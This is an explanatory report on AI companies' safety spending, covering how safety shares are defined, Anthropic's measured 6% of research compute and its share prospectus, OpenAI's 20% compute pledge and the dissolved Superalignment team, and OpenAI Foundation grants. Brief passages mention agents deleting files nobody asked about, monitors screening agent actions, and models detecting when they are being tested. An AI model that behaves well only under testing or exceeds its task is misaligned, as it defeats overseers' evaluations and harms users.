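# How much AI companies spend on safety: testing, filtering, human review and safety research

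## What counts as safety spending, and what it is compared with

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies spend part of their money on preventing harm, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deleting files nobody asked it to touch. Researchers study why models misbehave, and testers try to provoke bad behaviour before a model goes on sale. Once customers are using the model, smaller programs screen the traffic, and people read the cases those programs flag. Holding a model back for more tests also costs a company the income it would have earned in the meantime, but its accounts don't record this loss.

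Almost no company publishes a safety budget. The public more often sees a percentage, which means little without knowing what the company counted as safety and what it divided by. A "safety share" is safety spending as a percentage of some total, which should be stated every time.

Both developers and deployers pay for AI safety. A developer trains its own models, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT and Anthropic does for Claude. A deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, builds a product or process on a model, often one that somebody else trained. Compute, or computing power, tends to be a developer's largest expense, both for safety and for everything else. It can be measured in chip-hours or in what those hours cost.

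### The kinds of spending

Safety research is a yearly cost for the developer, which pays salaries and sets chips aside for experiments. The main branches are alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and evaluation (measuring what it can and will do). Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives these three as examples of what Anthropic counted when it measured its own safety work. Universities, charities and governments also fund safety research, but their spending doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

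Developers pay for pre-release testing again with each new model. It includes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave before others do. This testing costs about the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million. A deployer may have to test the model again at its own expense, since a model that behaves well in general conversation can still make mistakes in a pharmacy's ordering system.

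Filters run whenever the main model runs, so their cost grows with traffic. A safeguard classifier is a smaller model or added component that checks requests and answers for misuse. A monitor checks what agents do and flags or stops harmful actions. Engineers express the cost of either as overhead, which is the extra compute as a percentage of the compute used by the main model. The developer pays for filtering on its own service. A deployer pays for any second filter it adds, and a deployer that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays for all the filtering or goes without.

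The number of human reviewers a company needs depends on how many cases its automated filters pass on to them. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before it ran. A second system then flagged one or two transcripts in a thousand, and about fifty high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. These cases came from the company's own agents. Reviewing customers' conversations is usually the job of a trust and safety department, which writes and enforces the rules on use. In both settings, each flagged case adds to the cost of human review, so a stricter filter makes review more expensive.

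External evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or check its safety claims. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several such organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The developer may pay a fee for this work. If the evaluator is a government institute or a grant-funded nonprofit, it pays its own staff, and the developer provides mostly access, compute and engineers' time. A budget that listed only fees would therefore show almost no spending for a large amount of evaluation work.

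Delay is the hardest item to price. The developer loses the revenue that a new model would have brought in but still has to pay its bills. Anthropic, for example, has promised Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 regardless of use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, which draws on the prospectus for the company's first sale of shares to the public (its IPO). But Anthropic also wrote in the filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Some of the chips freed by postponing a training run could therefore serve paying customers, and the real loss from waiting would be any lead over rivals that the delayed model might have given.

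### Where the edges blur

Some spending improves both safety and usefulness. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it to follow instructions. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This training teaches the assistant both to refuse to explain how to build a bomb and to write better business letters, so there is no separate bill for safety. A developer that counts all of this training as safety spending will report a much larger safety budget than one that does identical work and counts none of it.

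Tests also serve two purposes. The safety team can use a test of how well a model finds flaws in software to learn how much a hacker could do with the model, and the sales team can use the same results to decide what to advertise.

Any count of safety spending needs a rule for work that advances both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen (2026), who propose regular public reports on compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count everything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Anthropic used a narrower rule, counting compute as capability research if it advanced both aims equally, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. An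 outsider also cannot subtract capability research from the total and call the remainder safety, because some of the remainder is narrow product development.

Security spending is hard to classify because it serves two purposes. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft keeps the model away from criminals, but it also protects the developer's most valuable property, which the developer would do even if it cared nothing for safety. Legal compliance is also hard to classify. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the work of the lawyers who draft it could be counted as either safety spending or ordinary legal spending. Anthropic's public overview of its voluntary commitments groups safety, security and responsible development together, which is sensible for explaining policy but does not help divide a budget.

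### The choice of total

Research compute, the narrowest of the usual totals, is the compute used to develop models through experiments, training and tests. All compute adds the chips used to answer customers and run the filters. It may also include idle chips, and Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and newly delivered racks as a separate category. Staff can be measured by headcount or payroll. Operating costs are everything the company spends to run its business in a year, and revenue is what customers pay it. Dividing safety spending by the number of users gives an amount per person instead of a percentage.

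A hypothetical developer, Tarnmoor, illustrates how much it matters what is counted as safety spending and what it is compared with. Tarnmoor spends $10 billion in a year: $4 billion on research compute, $2 billion on compute for serving customers (including filters), $1 billion on 2,000 employees and $3 billion on everything else. It has 50 million users and $5 billion in revenue. Its $500 million safety budget includes $240 million for compute for safety research and tests, $80 million for running the filters, $150 million for 300 employees, and $30 million for outside evaluators and contract red-teamers. A narrow definition would count only alignment and interpretability research, which accounts for $100 million of the budget in compute and salaries.

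| What Tarnmoor counts | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research, $100 million | Operating costs, $10 billion | 1% |
| Compute for safety research and tests, $240 million | All compute, $6 billion | 4% |
| The whole safety budget, $500 million | Operating costs, $10 billion | 5% |
| Compute for safety research and tests, $240 million | Research compute, $4 billion | 6% |
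| The whole safety budget, $500 million | Revenue, $5 billion | 10% |
| Safety staff, 300 people | All staff, 2,000 people | 15% |

Every row is true of the same company in the same year. The safety budget comes to $10 per user. Tarnmoor could also report higher spending by stretching the definition of safety. Adding $500 million of instruction training and $200 million of security and legal work would raise the share of operating costs from 5% to 12%.

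The gap between 6% and 15% partly reflects a real difference in the resources that safety work uses. Some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. According to Business Today, Anthropic gave this as a reason for calling compute an imperfect measure of safety investment. A developer with many safety researchers who need only modest computing power will appear to invest more in safety when measured by headcount than by compute.

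Revenue is the most misleading total to compare safety spending with, because it can change quickly for reasons unrelated to safety. If Tarnmoor's sales double next year and its safety budget stays the same, safety spending drops from 10% of revenue to 5%. Real swings have been larger. Anthropic's compute spending fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports, even though the spending itself rose. A developer with the same ratios that spent a steady 2% of its compute budget on safety would have seen its safety spending fall from 5% of revenue to 1%.

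Two developers' totals may not be comparable even when they have the same label. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. Anthropic pays for the compute used in these sales of its models and records all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, recorded 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the effect of this accounting choice on a developer's estimated compute at around 10 to 25%.

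News coverage can also change the total that a share is measured against. Anthropic's measured figure of about 6% was a share of research compute in one sample week. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presented it as a share of the company's "computing resources" and described the work as "safety monitoring", which changed both the total and the kind of spending.

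### Where a developer's money goes

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, has broken down the costs of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to disclose their finances to go public in January 2026. The Anthropic column is an estimate from press reports, in which staff costs cannot be separated from the remaining costs.

| Share of total costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
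|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Anthropic's prospectus later gave firmer numbers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The earlier estimate implied 70%. Its compute figure was close, at $6.8 billion, but its figure for all other expenses was far too low, partly because it was based on a projected loss that excluded depreciation and similar charges. Dividing a safety budget by the estimated total would have overstated safety's share of spending by nearly a third.

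In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, a little over half of its operating costs. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, with free public access making up the rest. Anthropic's filing leaves the split somewhat uncertain, because the company runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Another $3.2 billion went to sales, marketing and partners, mostly because cloud companies collected much larger fees for reselling Claude. When those fees rise, safety spending becomes a smaller share of operating costs, even though the fees don't affect how safe the model is.

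OpenAI's pattern is similar. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to the figure Epoch AI uses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, relays accounts that put OpenAI's total costs that year at $34 billion. Epoch AI also records testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Compute is such a large expense because developers pay for it both to develop models and to run them. Copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, but a model uses expensive chips every time it answers. Most research compute is spent on work that never becomes part of a finished product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs for released models took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and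 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. Here too, the choice of total can mislead. A $50 million testing programme would equal about 10% of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, but only 1% of the $5 billion it spent on research compute.

Payroll has not kept up with spending on compute, although staff are well paid. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That is about $7.5 million of compute a year for each employee.

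At this scale, even a small share is a lot of money. Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in 2023, so 1% of it was about $4 million. At the current yearly rate, 1% is about $400 million, more than MiniMax spent on its whole business in the first nine months of 2025. A developer growing like this could cut its safety share to a quarter and still have a safety budget more than twenty times as large as before. A $50 million pledge is about 0.125% of Anthropic's current yearly compute spending.

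## What companies have disclosed in reports and financial filings

Anthropic seems to be the only large developer that has measured and published the share of its resources that goes to safety. In September 2026 it reported that about 6% of its research compute had gone to safety work in the week of July 13 to 20. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company plans to publish such figures regularly, along with measurements of how much of its research Claude performs and how well the company oversees its agents.

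### Anthropic's sample week

Reuters reports that Anthropic called the percentages conservative because it had classified work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. If, for example, such work used a tenth of the research compute that week, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. Without knowing how much compute the mixed work used, an outsider can't tell whether the percentages understate safety research by half a percentage point or by several.

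The rule may be more generous to projects that lean towards safety, since it implies that a project which did slightly more for safety than for capability counted entirely as safety work. Under the stricter rule that Dean and Larsen propose, such a project would count as capability research, and the 6% figure would be lower.

Anthropic's outlook makes it harder to separate safety research from its other research. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds a paradox at the centre of the company's case to investors: Anthropic believes it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is more likely to act dangerously. A company with this view could count nearly all of its research as safety work. Anthropic didn't, which makes the 6% more credible.

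The 12% has a smaller total behind it. It is a share of the compute used in AI-driven research only, so 6% and 12% are not the two ends of a range, as Ghaffary's phrase "between 6 to 12%" might suggest. Taken together, the two percentages limit how much of the research compute AI could have been directing. Let *a* be the AI-driven fraction of research compute, and let *r* be the safety share of the rest, in percent. Then:

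6 = 12*a* + *r*(1 − *a*)

If AI drove a quarter of the research compute, the safety share of the remaining research was 4%, and if it drove 40%, that share was 2%. Allowing for rounding, AI can't have driven much more than half of the research compute, because the safety share of the rest would then be negative.

Anthropic may have given its agents an unusually large number of safety projects, but the gap between 6% and 12% could also come from the training of large models. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than a huge training run. If people were in charge of the biggest runs, those runs would count toward the total used to calculate the 6% but not the 12%. The higher percentage would then reflect how the training runs were counted, not whether agents care more about safety than their human colleagues do.

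Both figures are shares of research compute, so they are of little use for estimating spending on filters. The safeguard classifiers that check customers' requests run on the compute that serves customers, and Anthropic could double that filtering without changing the 6%. It is less clear whether the monitors that screen its own research agents count as research compute, because they run alongside the research without being part of it.

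Figures from a single week can't show a trend and may not be typical. If a developer takes chips away from customers for a few weeks to train a large model, its research compute grows and its safety share falls, even if its safety researchers keep all the compute they had. The same developer would report a higher safety share in a week between two large runs. Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down, so the July figures describe a period when developers were competing.

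Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a developer could increase the share of compute it uses for safety by running larger experiments without learning more from them.

### What 6% is worth in dollars

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of its spending on compute for safety work. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in that period. That leaves at least 73%, or about $6.5 billion. If all of that was research compute, and if the July share of 6% also applied to the first half of the year, safety work used about $390 million of it.

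The $390 million is 4.4% of Anthropic's spending on compute and 2.4% of its revenue, which The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts at $16.3 billion for the half-year. It is also 2.3% of operating costs, which were about $17 billion (revenue plus the operating loss of $693 million). The 4.4% is close to the 5% of all compute that an imagined developer gives to safety research in the starting assumption of Gan, an economist who models how a developer should divide its chips.

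Treating everything outside paying customers as research makes the result too high. Gan points out that the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use of its models. But paying customers account for at most 27%, so the remainder could be somewhat larger than 73%. Two other estimates of the research part give lower sums.

| Part of compute treated as research | Research compute, first half of 2026 | Safety compute at 6% | Share of revenue |
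|---|---|---|---|
| 73%: everything outside paying customers (Gan) | $6.5 billion | $390 million | 2.4% |
| 66%: training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware) | $5.9 billion | $350 million | 2.2% |
| 60%: an estimate for 2025 that Gan cites | $5.4 billion | $320 million | 2.0% |

The rows differ by about $70 million. Mixed work could change the total by much more. If it took up a tenth of the research compute in the first row, counting half of it as safety spending would add about $330 million and nearly double the total.

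The calculation also treats a share of computing power as an equal share of computing cost, but chips differ in price. If Anthropic counted chip-hours, its safety researchers' share of the cost would be below 6% with mostly older, cheaper chips and above 6% with mostly the newest ones.

The sample week came two weeks after the half-year ended, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the share was higher or lower in the spring. Anthropic's spending on compute was also rising fast. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter by Epoch AI's estimate, more than in the previous two quarters together. With the same 73% and 6%, safety work would have used about $440 million of compute that quarter, or 2.6% of revenue, which the newsletter thezvi gives as $16.8 billion. This may be the better guide to Anthropic's current rate of spending because the third quarter includes the sample week,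 but it relies on an outside estimate for compute and a split from the first half of the year.

The largest omission is staff pay. If Anthropic employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, their pay would add $150 million to the half-year and bring the total to about $540 million, or 3.3% of revenue. Both the headcount and the salary are invented, but they show that payroll alone could change the result by twice as much as the choice between the rows of the table. The calculation also leaves out the cost of external evaluators, filters on customer traffic and human review of flagged conversations. Apart from the assumption about research compute, the known gaps mostly make the estimate too low, so Anthropic's whole safety budget was probably larger than $390 million.

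When a company is short of chips, using them for safety can also mean giving up more revenue than the chips cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent about $2.4 billion on the compute that served them, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that rate, $390 million of compute could have brought in about $2.7 billion. That estimate is probably too high, since new customers might pay less than existing ones and cloud companies take a cut of many sales. Still, the lost revenue explains why a safety team might have to compete for chips at a company that can easily afford them.

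### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft of its prospectus with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. Reporters obtained the draft in September, and the company published a later version on October 26.

Anthropic's draft IPO filing gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, and Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive", that its returns were unclear, and that the company had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive talent and safety. In its account of the draft, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that safety research also competes with the development of new models for compute,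 money and skilled researchers.

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors who might later sue over a risk they weren't warned about. When Anthropic calls the returns on safety unclear, it is declining to promise shareholders a profit from safety research, not judging whether the research makes models safer. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also wrote in the draft prospectus that it expected the market to reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI.

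The reference to limited funds also needs qualification, because money is probably not what limits safety research at Anthropic today. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, which is more than 300 times the estimate of $390 million. Its spending commitments are much larger than its cash holdings. The Indian Express cites a tally by *The New York Times* of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. But Anthropic told investors that the availability of compute would be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. If chips are scarce, a larger safety team has to take them from customers or from capability research.

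In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote far more about risks than about the cost of preventing them. Risk factors filled about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the draft, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 of 335 pages in the public version. SpaceX, which launches rockets and owns the AI developer xAI, listed its risks in 38 pages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the risk section covers harm to shareholders and leaves out much of the harm to everyone else. The length of a risk section doesn't show how much a company spends on safety, because warnings cost little to write.

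A few of Anthropic's warnings to investors concern what safety spending can achieve. The company said that models may detect when they are being tested, and that this seriously limits its ability to assess their safety. It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If both warnings are right, a company that doubled its testing budget might not learn twice as much, because more tests would not expose a model that behaves well only during tests, and extra chips would do little to help a team that has run out of time.

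The draft contains no safety figure, though Anthropic could have added one before the public version. Accounts of the public version suggest that it did not. The ten main takeaways in thezvi's close reading cover cash, compute commitments and control of the company. The only one about safety spending gives no amount, just thezvi's judgement that Anthropic is playing down how much it would be willing to pay for safety. The Indian Express reports that the public version disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns, but the cost of that delay was not given.

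American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to break that total down by purpose. This helps explain why investors learn so little about safety budgets from financial filings. The salaries of safety researchers and capability researchers can go into the same line. Anthropic also runs its chips as a single pool, so an accountant could add up their cost without knowing what each chip was used for. Anthropic's workloads had to be sorted before it could publish its 6% figure, which may be why the figure covers only one week.

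Anthropic could also disclose its safety spending in the reports it must make as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public mission and the interests of people affected by the business. Anthropic's mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires such a company to set standards for its mission and report on its progress at least once every two years, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The law does not require an independent audit of the report, and a company can describe its progress without publishing a budget.

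In Chakravorti's view, Anthropic's public-benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results. A safety budget would also measure effort, but it would be more useful than a list of projects because readers could follow it from year to year and compare it with the company's other spending. Shareholders might also want a budget as evidence for a lawsuit. They can sue the board of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission if they hold at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. A shareholder who suspected Anthropic of underfunding its safety teams would find that hard to prove without knowing how much those teams received.

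### The other large developers

No measured safety share is publicly known for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai or MiniMax. This is weak evidence about how much they spend, because a developer with a large safety programme might withhold the figure to keep rivals from working out how much compute it had left for new models. A developer with almost no safety programme has a more obvious reason to withhold it. A company with a reputation for caution gains the most from publishing its share. If that is why Anthropic published first, its 6% is more likely to be above the typical share than below it.

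OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it would not list its shares while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with the same duty to report every two years. On safety and security, its founding documents also require the board to consider only the company's mission, not the interests of shareholders, according to CNA. The board could therefore approve an expensive safety programme without showing that it would pay off, but it doesn't have to tell the public what it approved.

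In September 2026, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and disclosed six cases. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. He proposed perplexity as a common yardstick that could inform shared safety standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, welcomed the release as more than Anthropic had shared, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity tracks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It could help companies agree on when to slow down, but it doesn't show how OpenAI divides its chips between safety and capability.

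Outside estimates of OpenAI's finances also don't separate safety from other research and development. The estimates Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which would put research and development at about $8 billion. Safety would have cost about $80 million at 1% of that amount and about $800 million at 10%, and the figures available to outsiders are consistent with either.

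Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta each report research and development spending as a single sum that also covers products such as phones or headsets and the software that places advertisements. If either company said that 1% of this sum went to AI safety, readers could not compare that with Anthropic's 6% without knowing how much of the sum went to AI. Investors in SpaceX have a similar problem because xAI is only one of its businesses. Press comparisons of the SpaceX and Anthropic filings have covered the number of pages on risk, not the money spent to reduce it.

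Epoch AI's breakdown of costs for Z.ai and MiniMax, which are much smaller, has no category for safety. If they had matched Anthropic's 6%, MiniMax would have spent about $8.5 million on safety compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai about $11 million in the first half of that year. Either amount would pay for a modest team and its experiments, but an investor might not be able to tell from the research line in either company's accounts whether it had been spent.

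## Pledges of money and compute, and what became of them

OpenAI has not published measurements of the share of its resources that goes to safety, but in July 2023 it promised to devote a fifth of the compute it then had to making future AI systems safe. Its charitable arm has since promised billions of dollars for causes that include AI safety. Pledges like these are evidence of what a company intended, or wanted others to think it intended, but what it later spends can be quite different.

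### A fifth of the compute "secured to date"

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, were to lead a new Superalignment team. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that system's work.

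The words "secured to date" made the pledge a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by then, and its supply tripled every year. (Tripling is plausible, since OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026 is about three times what it reportedly spent in 2025.) The pledge could have meant 20 units every year, or 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years.

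| Year of the pledge | All compute | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team which reading was right. The person thought the promise could even have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. In the example, 2 units a year followed by 14 in the last year would keep the promise without alignment ever receiving more than 2% of OpenAI's compute. Even the generous reading averages 2% over the four years, far below the third of AI research budgets that some researchers cited by Gan want spent on safety and ethical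 use.

Readers could easily miss how small the promise might become. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A reader could take that to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire by 2027, or 800 units in the example instead of 80 or 20. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, gives an unrelated figure of about 20% for the compute overhead that OpenAI's new safety monitoring added in August 2026.

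### Refused requests and a dissolved team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Days later Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

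OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter, and researchers who needed more before the next allocation could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

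Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the boardroom fight can't fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI was already giving other work priority while Sutskever, one of its most influential people, was running the team.

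OpenAI published the promise, and Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. He gave no figures. The claims about the repeated refusals, the executives' roles and the team never coming near 20% come from unnamed people, who told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticized the company publicly, although Altman said it had never done so.

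The shortage is credible because the sources agree with one another and with Leike. But they were describing one team, and may not have known how much compute OpenAI's other safety researchers had. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development.

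By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, one of its founders. Losing that many researchers also affects a compute pledge, because fewer alignment researchers are left to use the promised chips.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. In their letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024), they described the promise as "20 percent of its computing resources", leaving out the wording that fixed the total as of 2023.

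OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31 that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports. Kwon added that the commitment had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team, and Altman made the same point on X. The reply did not include the amount of compute used so far.

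The original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but it also expected many other teams to contribute. The purpose of the pledge had since broadened, though. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as additional. If it now counts that work toward the 20%, it could keep the promise with compute it would have used anyway.

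The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, so on the most literal reading OpenAI hasn't broken it. OpenAI was slow to provide the compute in 2023, but could now catch up cheaply. If the compute it had secured by July 2023 was worth $5 billion (an invented figure, since OpenAI never disclosed the real one), the promised fifth would cost $1 billion, or about a week of its expected compute spending in 2026. But alignment researchers would still have gone without that compute in the years when it was a large share of OpenAI's total.

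According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's critical review of the company, OpenAI has dissolved three more teams focused on safety since 2024: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Their members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company. But when a promise belongs to the whole company, no single team can notice that its share is missing. There is fairly strong evidence that the Superalignment team received much less than most readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected. Only OpenAI can know whether the company as a whole is on course to keep the promise.

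### The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion and $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds most of its wealth as a stake in the company rather than as cash. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of advanced AI. It set no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. At $1 billion a year, giving away the full amount would take 25 years.

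In March 2026 the Foundation made a firmer promise of at least $1 billion. WTOP wrote that the Foundation would grant the money over the next year, while Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) said "this year", which would end three months sooner. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The Foundation therefore seems to have met either deadline for approving grants, though not yet for paying them.

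Only a small part of the $1 billion appears to be for AI safety in the sense of making models behave well. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) notes that the first $100 million went to life sciences. Another $250 million went to research on AI and the economy, according to the newsletter Sources. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed 163 community nonprofits that would share $50 million.

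The resilience programme received more than $130 million in its first round, in June, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which relays a post by Altman. The money covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on children, but the Foundation has not said how it divided the sum. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion. Counting all four areas as AI safety would raise the share to 13%. The announced grants total about $655 million, so roughly a third of the approved money went to purposes not listed here, and some of it may also be for model safety.

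Model safety used to get a larger share of a much smaller budget. Observer reports that the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, about a quarter of it in two grants: $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to community groups, which left hardly anything for safety research. If the June grants were split equally, spending on model safety would have grown about seventeenfold in two years, while its share of the nonprofit's giving would have fallen from a quarter to a few percent.

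### Grants to outside researchers

The $1 million grant of 2024 went to a fund at the Meridian Institute, which managed the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety. The AI Safety Fund began that October with a little more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists, which is less than OpenAI now expects to spend on compute in two hours.

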